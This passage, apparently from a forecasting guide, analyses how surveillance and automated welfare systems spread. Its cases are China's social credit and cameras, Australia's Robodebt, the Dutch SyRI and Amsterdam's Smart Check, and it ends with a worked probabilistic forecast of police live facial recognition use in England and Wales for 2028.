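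Cost probably explains part of the difference. A small phone scanner cost as little as 10,000 yuan, and police could use it in ordinary investigations. Checkpoints and police posts need staff every day, and Amnesty International estimated that Xinjiang had 90,000 security personnel. ChinaFile also gives a political reason, that the government had not judged other regions' populations to need such scrutiny. That judgement could change, especially since unrest already leads police elsewhere to buy facial recognition.

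The research organisation C4ADS (2026) reported in May that data centres in Xinjiang still process biometric and behavioural data to target ethnic minorities. A surveillance system can therefore last for years in the region where the authorities tested it without spreading elsewhere as a whole.

### Five signs of extension

Five public signs suggest that a government means to extend a pilot: money for places outside the trial, a legal basis, a common technical standard, a body responsible for the system, and central evaluation of how well local governments carry it out. The table compares these signs for two parts of social credit and for the national camera programme.

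| Sign | Scores for citizens | Courts' defaulter list | Police cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Little dedicated funding | Courts already had staff and records | Over 14 billion yuan in Sharp Eyes purchases, 2016–2020 |
| Legal basis | Draft law stalled; penalties banned in 2019 | Court judgments and a 2015 ruling on spending limits | A 2015 policy that called existing laws "imperfect" |
| Technical standard | Each city chose its own scale | One list for the whole country | Incomplete; networks still fragmented in 2020 |
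| Responsible body | 47 institutions involved | Supreme People's Court | Thousands of buyers, mostly local police |
| Central evaluation | Cities graded on social credit work in general | Not needed to win local cooperation | Target of full coverage of key public places by 2020 |
| Result | A minority of cities, mostly voluntary | National | Very wide but uneven |

Budgets were the best indicator for distinguishing the cameras from the citizen scores. The relevant spending is outside the trial sites. Xinjiang's heavy spending on police posts showed how much the government cared about Xinjiang, but the absence of such spending elsewhere was more useful for forecasting. A small budget is weaker evidence against extension when an existing institution can do the work, as the courts did.

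A legal basis mattered much more for the scores than for the cameras. Human Rights Watch argues that many, perhaps all, of the surveillance practices it documented in Xinjiang were contrary to Chinese law, and the police used them anyway. This is probably because city officials feared punishment if a scoring scheme caused protests, while the Ministry of Public Security answers only to the Communist Party. A forecaster should find out whether anyone can stop an agency from going ahead without a law before treating the missing law as an obstacle.

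Standards and a single owner matter most when the parts of a system are useless on their own. A town's cameras help its own police even if the next county has no access to the footage, so cameras could spread through the 8,500 separate purchasers of surveillance equipment that ChinaFile identified. A national social credit score, however, needs every agency's data on one scale. Because 47 institutions were involved and two of the most powerful, the central bank and the NDRC, were building separate systems, nobody was in a position to produce one.

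Central evaluation was the most misleading sign. By 2023 the government had named 130 model cities and districts for social credit, and it also graded cities on their performance. The number of model cities grew steadily while compulsory scoring collapsed. The grades covered much more than citizen scores, including whether people could get off a blacklist after correcting an offence. Evaluation can also lead cities to comply only on paper, as City Z did. It is better evidence when it sets a measurable target for the component being forecast, as the camera programme did.

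A central order that narrows a trial deserves at least as much weight as any of these. The NDRC's July 2019 order was public more than a year before the deadline, and it removed the penalties that had made the citizen scores alarming.

These signs are easier to use if the forecaster separates two probabilities: that the programme goes national, and that the national version keeps the component in question. With no other information about a Chinese trial, a reasonable start for the first is 54 percent, the share of experiments in Wang and Yang's sample that went national. The 2014 plan justified a higher figure for social credit, perhaps 90 percent. Suppose a forecaster in 2018 also saw a 25 percent chance that a national system would include a compulsory score for citizens:

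> 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225

The July 2019 order was strong evidence against the compulsory score but hardly any evidence against the wider programme. If the order lowered the chance that a national social credit system would include such a score to 5 percent, the overall chance of a national citizen score would fall from about 23 to 4.5 percent, while the chance of a national system would stay at 90 percent.

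## Forecasting automated decisions in welfare agencies

Many welfare agencies serve a whole country, so one decision at head office can extend an automated check to every claimant. Australia's Department of Human Services used to investigate about 20,000 suspected overpayments a year, as the acting Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), reported in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. After automating the work in 2016, it sent about 20,000 letters a week, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, a chapter from an inquiry into the scheme.

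### Why offices differ from streets

Software used inside welfare offices is harder to find than cameras on the street. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes how reporters got key information about Rotterdam's welfare fraud algorithm only because officials sent it by accident. Abandoned systems are just as hard to find. For *Welfare system AI pilots dropped over 'false starts'*, Booth (2025) used freedom of information requests to establish that British ministers had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes for the welfare system. An analyst therefore has to rely on budgets, legislation, tribunal decisions and, where they exist, public registers of algorithms.

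Automation also depends on records that agencies already hold. The Australian department had been matching its payment records with employers' tax reports since 2004 and had stored the results since 2010–11. It could expand the checks, mostly by changing software, to cover earlier years, lower the threshold for sending a letter or add another kind of income. Cases per week or the number of benefits covered are more useful to forecast than the number of adopters, because such a system may only ever have one.

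Appeals and court rulings tend to set the limits on these systems. A successful appeal may correct one person's debt without changing the software, but a court ruling on the legal basis can stop the system everywhere on the same day. The chance of a shutdown in any given period can therefore stay near zero for years and then jump to almost 100 percent, so a low rate of past shutdowns is weak evidence that a system will last.

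### Robodebt

The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If someone did not explain a mismatch, the system spread the tax figure evenly across the fortnights and treated any excess over the reported income as undeclared. The system applied a simple fixed rule and used no machine learning.

Suppose a casual worker stays on an employer's books all year, earns A$26,000 from July to December, and then has no work and claims benefits from January to June. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. The system would calculate that the worker had A$13,000 in unreported income while on benefits, although every report was correct.

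The department had a serious case for automation. Its data matching produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and it had the resources to investigate only the riskiest 20,000 or so. Glenn accepted the aim of protecting public money and was satisfied that the system could calculate debts accurately when people gave it complete information.

In 2015 the department tried the new approach on 1,000 people and then on another 1,600. Staff ran the trial and calculated the debts themselves, often during phone calls. Almost 70 percent of cases led to a debt, averaging A$2,546. Only about 2 percent of people appealed, which was below the normal rate.

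The trial measured much less than these figures suggest. Only 40 percent of people got in touch after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's figures, so the department probably had no better evidence than the tax records for roughly four people in five. The 70 percent shows how often the method produced a debt, and the averaging itself could have created some of those debts. The low appeal rate was also weak evidence that the debts were correct. Reviewers had decided eight appeals and changed the original decision in seven, though mostly to correct slight miscalculations.

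The pilot's final results also came too late to influence the main decision. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), but the final report is dated 25 August.

Staff then handled 100,000 cases by the new method. In July 2016 the department released about 1,000 cases into the online system, and in September it began the full rollout. It planned 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, about 39 times the old yearly total. In the staff-run phase, everyone who responded had spoken to a compliance officer. The online version sent people to a website, and until January 2017 its first letter gave no phone number. The officers' help had been a kind of extra effort specific to the pilot, and the savings depended on removing it. The department first carried out comprehensive user testing in February 2017,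 with 26 people.

In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reports that the government stopped raising debts solely by averaging that November. The New Daily (2023) reported that by then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

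The government agreed in 2020 to repay the money with A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the terms). The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. The legal magazine LSJ reported that officials had expected the measure to collect more than A$1 billion.

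An analyst in 2015 could have forecast the scheme's rapid spread, since it already showed several signs of national extension, including a budget and a single agency in charge. The analyst could also have partly foreseen the danger of averaging. The Conversation cites official statistics from 2014 showing that pay varied between pay periods for about 53 percent of casual workers, a share broadly stable since 2008.

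But officials kept the most important evidence from the public and even from Cabinet. The social services department received advice in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal to Cabinet disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal problem. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with legislation, which would have reassured most analysts. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases, which was a better warning than the Ombudsman's conclusion, but the scheme continued.

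### SyRI

The Dutch system SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) linked records from different public bodies to pick out people worth investigating for fraud. By law it could draw on 17 categories of data, including tax, housing, debts and education. According to *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the state told The Hague District Court that SyRI used a "simple decision tree". Each warning sign earned points, with unlikely signs earning more, and a total above a cut-off produced a possible hit. Government analysts then reviewed the hits before sending risk reports to the agencies involved.

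The state said SyRI was a set of rules. The judges assumed that it did not yet use deep learning, a form of machine learning, but they could not check how it worked because the state kept the model secret. The law would have allowed the state to add deep learning later.

SyRI operated on a small scale. The judgment lists five projects since 2015, and DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reports that four local authorities had used it. The state confirmed that it had applied SyRI only in "problem" districts. Twenty-two projects used SyRI or its forerunners between 2008 and 2014, about three a year, so its use seems to have slowed after legislators gave it a legal basis in 2014.

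Agencies had to report the outcomes of the hits within 20 months of a project's start, so that inspectors could improve the model. These reports could have provided useful evidence, but the state did not disclose how it had validated the model. Opponents argued that the projects had achieved nothing. The court did not need to settle that point, because human rights law did not require proof of effectiveness in advance.

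On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life and had no binding effect, which removed the legal basis for every SyRI project at once. The court agreed with the state that fraud undermines support for social security and that the government should use new technology to fight fraud. But it objected that outsiders could not verify the model and that the people it flagged did not automatically find out they had been flagged. Nobody could tell whether the system was treating poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud.

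An analyst could have foreseen this risk. Before the ruling, the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, had warned that almost all personal data fell within SyRI's scope. The opponents filed their case in March 2018, and from then on a forecast needed to include an explicit probability that they would win.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check used machine learning. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city trained it on historical data to find patterns in 15 pieces of information about applications for social assistance. It labelled each new application "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy", and an employee checked the result.

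The city had been working since 2021 on Smart Check, a system meant to detect fraud while protecting applicants' rights, and had spent much time and money following recommended practice. It revised the model when early tests showed bias, then tried it on live applications from April to July 2023. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women. The city found the system neither fair nor effective and dropped it.

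Amsterdam's welfare AI pilot worked as a trial because the city tested the model on real applicants, looked for the harm it was worried about, and acted on what it found before extending the system. Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, instead treat the pilot as a failure that casts doubt on whether such programmes can ever be fair.

The register entry gave an analyst good reason to think the trial might end this way, because it committed the city to deciding afterwards whether the new method was better for residents. Careful testing also made Amsterdam more likely to discover a reason to stop, although the money already spent might have suggested that the city was determined to continue. One city's decision is only moderate evidence about others, since a less careful city might buy a similar model and never measure its bias.

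Of the three systems, the one with the simplest arithmetic did by far the most damage. Whether a system uses machine learning is a poor guide to how much harm it could do at scale, though it helps an analyst decide what to test for, such as patterns the model has picked up from past investigators' choices.

### From 20 errors to 400 a week

Suppose a system makes a mistake in 2 percent of cases. A pilot with 1,000 cases produces 20 errors, which staff can correct by hand. At 20,000 cases a week, the same rate produces 400 errors a week, or 20,800 a year.

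If each error takes five hours to correct, the pilot's errors take 100 hours, less than three weeks' work for one person. The full system makes 400 errors a week, which take 2,000 hours to correct, or about 53 people working 37.5 hours each. An agency with 30 people doing this work could correct 225 errors a week, so the backlog would grow by 175 a week, to about 9,100 after a year.

Even this assumes that staff know which cases are wrong. If 40 percent of the people affected respond, as in the Australian pilot, the agency hears about 160 of the 400 errors. The other 240 can become debts that nobody questions. The error rate may also rise as the program expands, because agencies tend to start with the most suspicious cases. In that pilot, cases in the targeted risk categories led to a debt 76.8 percent of the time, compared with 69.6 percent overall.

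An unchanged percentage can make a rollout look safer than it is. About 20 percent of Robodebt cases ended with no debt after the department had contacted the person. Glenn thought it was wrong to call this an error rate, since the manual system had produced a similar share, and the scheme's defenders in the Parliament of Australia inquiry repeated the point. But going from 20,000 investigations a year to 20,000 letters a week raises that 20 percent from 4,000 people a year to 4,000 a week, each of whom may have to find old payslips to show that they owe nothing.

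### What to check before a rollout

Review capacity is the easiest of these problems to estimate in advance. An analyst needs the planned weekly number of cases, the number of staff who can change a decision, and the time each case takes. If an agency publishes only the first figure, the analyst can still work out how many staff it would need and check whether the budget includes them.

The law has to authorize the particular method an agency uses. Australian law allowed the department to match data and recover debts, but not to infer a fortnight's income from a yearly total. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law, and that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Following the second recommendation would also have addressed much of the Dutch court's objection to SyRI,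 which the court ruled against even though a statute authorized it.

The trial's results are useful only if it tested the version the agency intends to roll out. A reader can compare the trial with the planned rollout on who gathers the evidence, what happens when a claimant doesn't reply, and how easily a claimant can reach someone who can change the decision. Robodebt's move from the old manual process to the website changed all three, and its pilot tested only part of the change.

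Bad answers to these questions should lower an analyst's estimate of how long a system will last more than the estimated chance that it will spread. The answers for Robodebt were all bad, and it still went national. Suppose an analyst gives a system an 80 percent chance of national use within two years, and a 40 percent chance that a court or minister will then stop it within another five. The chance that it spreads and lasts those five years is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent. Better legal authority might raise that figure to 70 percent without making the rollout more likely.

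### Britain's bank account checks

Britain is now introducing a check that raises the same questions. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) require banks to search their own records for accounts that receive certain benefits but seem to break the eligibility rules. The checks will start with Universal Credit, Pension Credit and Employment and Support Allowance.

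The published examples are simple rules. The consumer group Which? lists two: having more than £16,000 in savings while claiming Universal Credit, and appearing to spend more than four weeks abroad while receiving Pension Credit.

The DWP already uses tax data to check income automatically, but it relies on claimants to report their savings and time abroad. GB News' *DWP benefits crackdown* cites the department's estimate that it overpaid £9.5 billion in Universal Credit, 10.5 percent of spending on the benefit. The DWP expects the legislation as a whole to save £1.5 billion over five years, according to GB News' *DWP confirms when it will start monitoring bank accounts*. That averages £300 million a year, about 3 percent of the Universal Credit overpayments. Even if the DWP achieves these savings, most of the overpayments will remain, so ministers will have a reason to extend the checks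 to more benefits or more rules.

The main objection is that banks will search the accounts of people nobody suspects of anything. A large balance can also have an innocent explanation, such as money a claimant is holding for a relative.

This power has a much stronger legal basis than Robodebt had. Parliament approved it specifically and must approve any extension to other benefits. The DWP code of practice allows a request only when the minister considers it necessary and proportionate, and banks can face a penalty for handing over transaction details. But the department will not publish the full list of rules, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which was the basis of the SyRI ruling, also applies in Britain, so a similar challenge is possible. It is less likely to succeed because the Dutch ruling does not bind British courts and this system shares far less data than SyRI did.

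Review capacity is harder to judge. The DWP promises that a person will take part in any later decision affecting someone's benefits, but how much protection this gives depends on how long that person has for each case. Suppose, for illustration, that banks flagged 20,000 accounts a week and each took an hour to review. The department would need about 530 full-time staff. With 200, it would have to cut each review to about 22 minutes or let a backlog build up.

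The DWP's plan for testing is more cautious than Australia's. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the DWP will begin with a small number of financial institutions, in a period called "Test and Learn", and then gradually include all relevant ones. The stated aim is to make the measure "workable and effective". A trial could meet that aim by showing that banks can send the right data, without measuring how often the flags are wrong or how long claimants wait for a correction.

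The bank checks seem more likely to last than the dropped prototypes Booth describes, which were AI tools for jobs such as staff training and speeding up disability payments. The checks use simple rules and are backed by an Act of Parliament and a savings target. A reasonable estimate is an 85 percent chance that the DWP extends them beyond the first test institutions by the end of 2028. If it does, the chance that a court or minister suspends them by that date is perhaps 10 percent. The estimate for suspension should rise if the department expands the checks without publishing how many flags proved wrong, or if it starts cutting payments before anyone has reviewed the case.

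## A worked forecast: live facial recognition in England and Wales

This section forecasts how many of the 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales will use live facial recognition during 2028. A force counts if it runs the technology in public at least once that year, whether from its own van, a borrowed van or fixed cameras. Searches of stored photographs and identity checks that officers make with a phone app do not count. The answer will come from the deployment records that forces publish by 30 June 2029.

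The British Transport Police began a six-month trial at London stations in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (2026), but that force polices the railways and is not one of the 43.

Shaw (2026), in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform*, reports that an unpublished review for the government probably recommends merging the 43 police forces into fewer than a dozen. The forecast therefore counts the 43 force areas as they stood in December 2026. If a merged force covers four of these areas and uses the cameras in three, it adds three to the total. Mergers before 2028 look unlikely, though, because Shaw saw no prospect yet of the legislation they need.

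### From two forces to sixteen

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tried live facial recognition in 2016 and South Wales Police in 2017, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* (2025). At the Champions League football final in Cardiff in June 2017, 2,297 of the South Wales system's 2,470 alerts (93 percent) were false. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Met's trials for an independent review, published in 2019. They could confirm only 8 of 42 alerts as correct and thought a court might well find the trials unlawful.

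In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident. The judges found that the force's policies left officers too much choice over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias by race or sex. Parliament's science office, POST, summarises the ruling as one against covert use, although the deployments Bridges challenged were overt. South Wales Police paused its deployments but resumed them within three years, because the ruling allowed forces to continue if they wrote tighter rules.

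By then the software was much better. POST reports that the National Physical Laboratory found a "substantial improvement" in 2023 and no difference in performance between population groups. In 2024–25, 10 of the 2,077 alerts from the Met's system were false, or about 1 in 200, compared with 93 in 100 at the Cardiff final.

Those errors came from the software and settings used in 2017, but a forecaster who judged live facial recognition by its first trials would have treated them as a lasting feature of the technology. Small changes in accuracy have a large effect on the share of false alerts, because very few people in a crowd are on a watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are wanted. If the software wrongly matches 1 person in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alerts and at most 10 true ones, so at least 91 percent are false. At the Met's recent rate of about 3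 in a million, the same crowd would usually produce no false alerts. A forecaster in 2019 would have done better to give a separate probability that the error rate would fall a hundredfold.

Some of the improvement may come from stricter settings. Police can raise the score required for a match, which reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people. Accuracy can also still differ between groups. Tensor's *UK Police Forces continue Facial Recognition deployments*, a supplier's blog post, reports that Essex Police paused its system in March 2026 after a study found it more likely to correctly identify men than women, and Black participants than others.

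Few forces adopted live facial recognition as soon as the software improved. The table lists the 14 forces that the civil liberties group Statewatch had identified by June 2026 (*England*, 2026) and two more that announced launches for the autumn.

| End of year | Forces known to have used it | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | Metropolitan |
| 2017 | 2 | South Wales |
| 2018 to 2022 | 2 | None |
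| 2023 | 3 | Essex |
| 2024 | 4 to 6 | Bedfordshire, and possibly North Wales and Suffolk |
| 2025 | 11 | Greater Manchester, Surrey, Sussex, Thames Valley, West Yorkshire, and North Wales and Suffolk if not earlier |
| November 2026 | 16 | Hampshire, Cambridgeshire, Norfolk, Lancashire, Avon and Somerset |

POST's count of 13 forces in March 2026 fits this series. The early figures are minimums, because many forces first tried the technology with vans and officers from elsewhere, according to *Bedfordshire Police deploy NeoFace Watch*, a page by the supplier, NEC. Some dates are also uncertain. Local radio described an operation in Norwich on 21 November 2026 as a first use, although Statewatch had listed Norfolk months earlier. Either date puts Norfolk in the 2026 row.

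The last two entries are based on announcements. Lancashire Police's *Live facial recognition to launch in county* (2026) gave 4 September as the date of the force's first deployment, in Blackpool. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned to start in Bath on 25 November using equipment from South Wales Police, subject to final authorisation.

The number of police forces using live facial recognition understates its growth in 2024, because the early users were deploying it much more often. Liberty Investigates found at least 256 deployments that year, up from 63 in 2023, although few new forces had joined. The number of forces then rose quickly in 2025, after the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, paid for ten vans for seven forces. Bedfordshire started using the vans in September, Greater Manchester in October, Surrey in November and Thames Valley in December.

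### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tested cameras fixed to lampposts in central Croydon, south London. Staff watched the feeds remotely while officers on the street made the stops. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Statewatch quotes the Met as reporting one false alert, but adds that the force had not released its full evaluation. The Met said it would include information on the pilot in an annual report due around October.

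The Croydon arrests are good evidence that fixed cameras can find wanted people, but weaker evidence of how many people other forces would arrest. Police in Croydon made one arrest for about every 2,700 people who passed the cameras. Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or one for about every 18,800. Croydon's rate was about seven times as high, perhaps because more wanted people pass through a busy London centre, or because the two forces used different watchlists or had different numbers of officers ready to make stops. A rural force that budgeted for Croydon's rate would probably make fewer arrests than it had planned for.

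The claim about crime is much weaker. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) cites Met figures showing that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21 percent. Comparing the same months in two years removes seasonal effects, but it doesn't show how much crime would have fallen without the cameras. If crime had fallen by 8 percent in similar town centres without cameras, for example, only 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall would be left to explain.

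Crime may fall during a pilot for reasons other than the cameras. Police tend to test live facial recognition where crime is high, and an area with an unusually bad year often improves the next year anyway. The pilot also brought extra officers to the streets, who may have deterred offenders whether or not the cameras were on. Some offenders may have moved to the next district. The Met could learn far more by choosing at random which weeks to switch the cameras on, keeping the same number of officers there throughout, and also counting crime in neighbouring districts.

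For a forecast of adoption, though, the reported figures matter more than the corrected ones. The Home Office used the Croydon results to support its plans, and the Met decided to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

### Vans, courts and a new law

In January 2026 the Home Office announced 40 more vans. It now describes an £11 million investment that triples the number available to forces, which would be right if they had about 20 before. Statewatch puts the new total at 50, but that seems to count only the original ten and leave out the vans that the Met, South Wales and Essex already had. Either total would be enough for every force to have one, though as of June nobody had said which forces would get the new vans or when.

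The courts have so far allowed the expansion. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Met's policy by Shaun Thompson, whom police had stopped after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The claimants argued that the policy was too unclear to justify interfering with people's rights. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) notes that the challenge was narrow and left significant questions unanswered. Carlo said they planned to appeal (Local Government Lawyer, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*).

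On 4 November 2026 the government announced a law specifically on police use of facial recognition. Each use would have to be proportionate and based on intelligence suggesting that wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog would oversee the police and could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology. Independent testers would have to check the software for bias, and a code of practice would set detailed rules.

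These proposals belong to a planned Police Reform Bill that had not reached Parliament by mid-November. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked what tests of necessity and proportionality it would contain, and whether the new watchdog would have enough money.

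The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect police to use it for an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail if it cannot keep up with criminals' use of technology. Ministers can also cite Home Office research from 2025, in which 64 percent of people supported police use of facial recognition and 11 percent opposed it.

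Civil liberties groups object that police scan everyone who walks past in order to find a few suspects. Big Brother Watch wants the law to restrict the technology to "only the most exceptional circumstances", and Statewatch would prohibit most uses. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, the London Assembly member Zoë Garbett (2026) objects on constitutional grounds that no Act of Parliament specifically allows police to use the technology. Statewatch accepts that arguments based on inaccuracy will probably lose force as the software improves, but the objection to mass scanning would remain even if the software made no mistakes.

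There are therefore several signs that police use will spread nationally, including money for places outside the first trials, a planned legal basis and a planned national regulator. None of the main proposals would end police use. The law could still slow its spread, especially if the final text sets a demanding test for each deployment.

### A starting rate

The adoption hazard comes first. In 2025 between five and seven forces started, out of the 37 to 39 that had not used it before. In 2026 five started out of 32. Pooling the two years gives:

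> (5 + 5) / (37 + 32) = 14.5 percent, if six forces had used it by the end of 2024
>
> (7 + 5) / (39 + 32) = 16.9 percent, if only four had

The starting rate is therefore about 16 percent a year. From 2017 to 2024 only three to five forces started, or about 1 percent a year, and that rate would add hardly any forces by 2028. Using it would be a serious mistake because central funding has since changed the conditions.

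The exit hazard has less evidence behind it. Essex is the only force known to have paused in 2026, which is about 8 percent of the 13 forces using the system in March. A pause of some months does not mean a whole year without use, so 4 percent is a reasonable estimate. The American cities that dropped Flock's cameras are a reason not to set the hazard at zero.

England and Wales have 43 police forces, and the government wants all of them to have access to live facial recognition, so the forecast can use 43 as its ceiling instead of estimating one from a growth curve.

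### Three scenarios for funding and law

Two judgements define the scenarios. There is an 80 percent chance that most of the remaining forces will have a van, or regular access to one, by early 2028. That allows for slow purchasing, and for the absence of a published list of recipients in June. There is a 5 percent chance that a court ruling or a restrictive law keeps most forces from using the technology throughout 2028. This is low because the Met won in the High Court, the government is writing a law to support continued use, and even the 2020 defeat led to a pause, not an end. Combining them gives:

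> Vans in time, law allows use: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76
>
> Vans late, law allows use: 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19
>
> Legal halt, with or without vans: 0.05

If the vans arrive late, the recent rate of 16 percent continues. If they arrive in time, adoption should be much faster. Six of the seven forces given vans in the first round had used the technology by the end of 2025, and the seventh, Hampshire, followed in 2026. But at least some of those forces had bid for their vans, so they were probably keener than the rest. In this case, the forecast assumes that 50 percent of the remaining forces start in 2027 and 60 percent of those still left start in 2028. Some of the remaining forces have already begun to prepare. Dorset Police and Devon & Cornwall Police adopted live facial recognition policies in July 2026, and North Yorkshire Police (2026) was getting ready to use regional vans without buying its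 own.

Each year's users come from the year before:

> users = last year's users × (1 − exit hazard) + last year's non-users × adoption hazard

The calculation starts with 16 users and 27 non-users in 2026.

| Scenario | Adoption hazard, 2027 and 2028 | Exit hazard | Users in 2027 | Users in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vans in time | 50%, then 60% | 2% | 16 × 0.98 + 27 × 0.50 = 29.2 | 29.2 × 0.98 + 13.8 × 0.60 = 36.9 |
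| Vans late | 16% both years | 4% | 16 × 0.96 + 27 × 0.16 = 19.7 | 19.7 × 0.96 + 23.3 × 0.16 = 22.6 |
| Legal halt | 5% both years | 30% | 16 × 0.70 + 27 × 0.05 = 12.6 | 12.6 × 0.70 + 30.4 × 0.05 = 10.3 |

All the hazards except the 16 percent are judgements. The doubt about the two autumn launches hardly affects the forecast. If Avon and Somerset's launch did not happen, the first scenario's result would fall by only about 0.2, because the force would probably start by 2028 anyway.

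### The median and the 80 percent interval

The weighted average of the three results is 0.76 × 36.9 + 0.19 × 22.6 + 0.05 × 10.3, or about 33. This average doesn't show how far apart the scenarios are or how uncertain each one is. If forces made independent choices, chance alone would usually move the first result by no more than three either way. But neighbouring forces share vans, and the hazards could be wrong for all forces at once, so the next table gives each scenario a wider spread. The percentages in the three scenario columns are judgements, centred roughly on the calculated results. The fifth column is their average, weighted by the probability of each scenario.

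| Forces using it in 2028 | Vans in time (0.76) | Vans late (0.19) | Legal halt (0.05) | Combined | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or fewer | 0% | 0% | 75% | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| 15–19 | 0% | 20% | 15% | 4.55% | 8.30% |
| 20–24 | 0% | 45% | 10% | 9.05% | 17.35% |
| 25–29 | 5% | 25% | 0% | 8.55% | 25.90% |
| 30–34 | 22% | 10% | 0% | 18.62% | 44.52% |
| 35–39 | 48% | 0% | 0% | 36.48% | 81.00% |
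| 40–43 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 19.00% | 100.00% |

For example, the sum for the 30–34 row is 0.76 × 22 + 0.19 × 10 = 18.62. The decimals are there only so readers can check the sums.

The median is the number of forces at which the running total passes 50 percent. The total is 44.5 percent at 34 forces. Spreading the next row evenly over its five numbers adds 7.3 points for each, so the total passes 50 percent at 35. The 80 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest tenths. By the same method, it runs from 20 forces, where the total passes 10 percent, to 41, where it passes 90 percent.

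The forecast is therefore a median of 35 forces, with an 80 percent interval from 20 to 41. The interval is wide mostly because the vans might not arrive in time or the law might not allow their use. Without those two uncertainties, it would shrink to between 31 and 42.

### If borrowing a van does not count

Under the main definition, a force that borrows a van for one afternoon counts as much as the Met. Cambridgeshire made its first scans with vans borrowed from Bedfordshire, and *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (Elworthy, 2026) shows that a force can scan many people this way.

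A stricter definition could require a force to use the technology on at least 12 days in 2028, with fixed cameras or a van that it owns or formally shares. Surrey and Sussex, which obtained two vans together, would both qualify if they used them often enough. Only ten forces clearly have such equipment now: the Met, South Wales, Essex and the seven in the first funded round.

Fewer forces would start each year, because each would need trained staff as well as occasional access to a van. With judged adoption hazards of 35 and then 45 percent and an exit hazard of 3 percent, the main scenario gives:

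> 2027: 10 × 0.97 + 33 × 0.35 = 21.3
>
> 2028: 21.3 × 0.97 + 21.7 × 0.45 = 30.4

If the vans are late, annual hazards of 5 percent for both adoption and exit give an expected 12.2 forces. A legal halt, with 2 percent adopting and 30 percent leaving each year, gives 6.1. The weighted average is then 0.76 × 30.4 + 0.19 × 12.2 + 0.05 × 6.1, or about 26. The stricter definition therefore lowers the average by seven, about a sixth of all the forces. The median falls by about the same amount, to 28, and a reasonable 80 percent interval runs from 10 to 36.

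### What should change the forecast

The forecast can also be put as a yes-or-no question: will at least 30 of the 43 forces use live facial recognition during 2028? The main definition applies. The last three rows of the combined table give 18.62 + 36.48 + 19.00, or about 74 percent. The same figure comes from the scenario probabilities, because 95 percent of the first scenario and 10 percent of the second lie at 30 or above:

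> 0.95 × 0.76 + 0.10 × 0.19 = 0.741

When news changes the probability of a scenario, the forecaster can update the forecast by putting the new figures into this line. Each row below starts from the original forecast, and the size of each change is a judgement.

| Event | What changes | At least 30 forces | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast, December 2026 | | 74% | 35 |
| By 30 June 2027, most remaining forces have a van or a named share of one | Chance of vans in time rises from 80% to 92% | 84% | 36 |
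| 30 June 2027 passes with no published allocation | Chance of vans in time falls to 50% | 50% | 29 |
| By 31 December 2027, the Court of Appeal rules against the Met | Chance of a legal halt rises from 5% to 25% | 59% | 32 |
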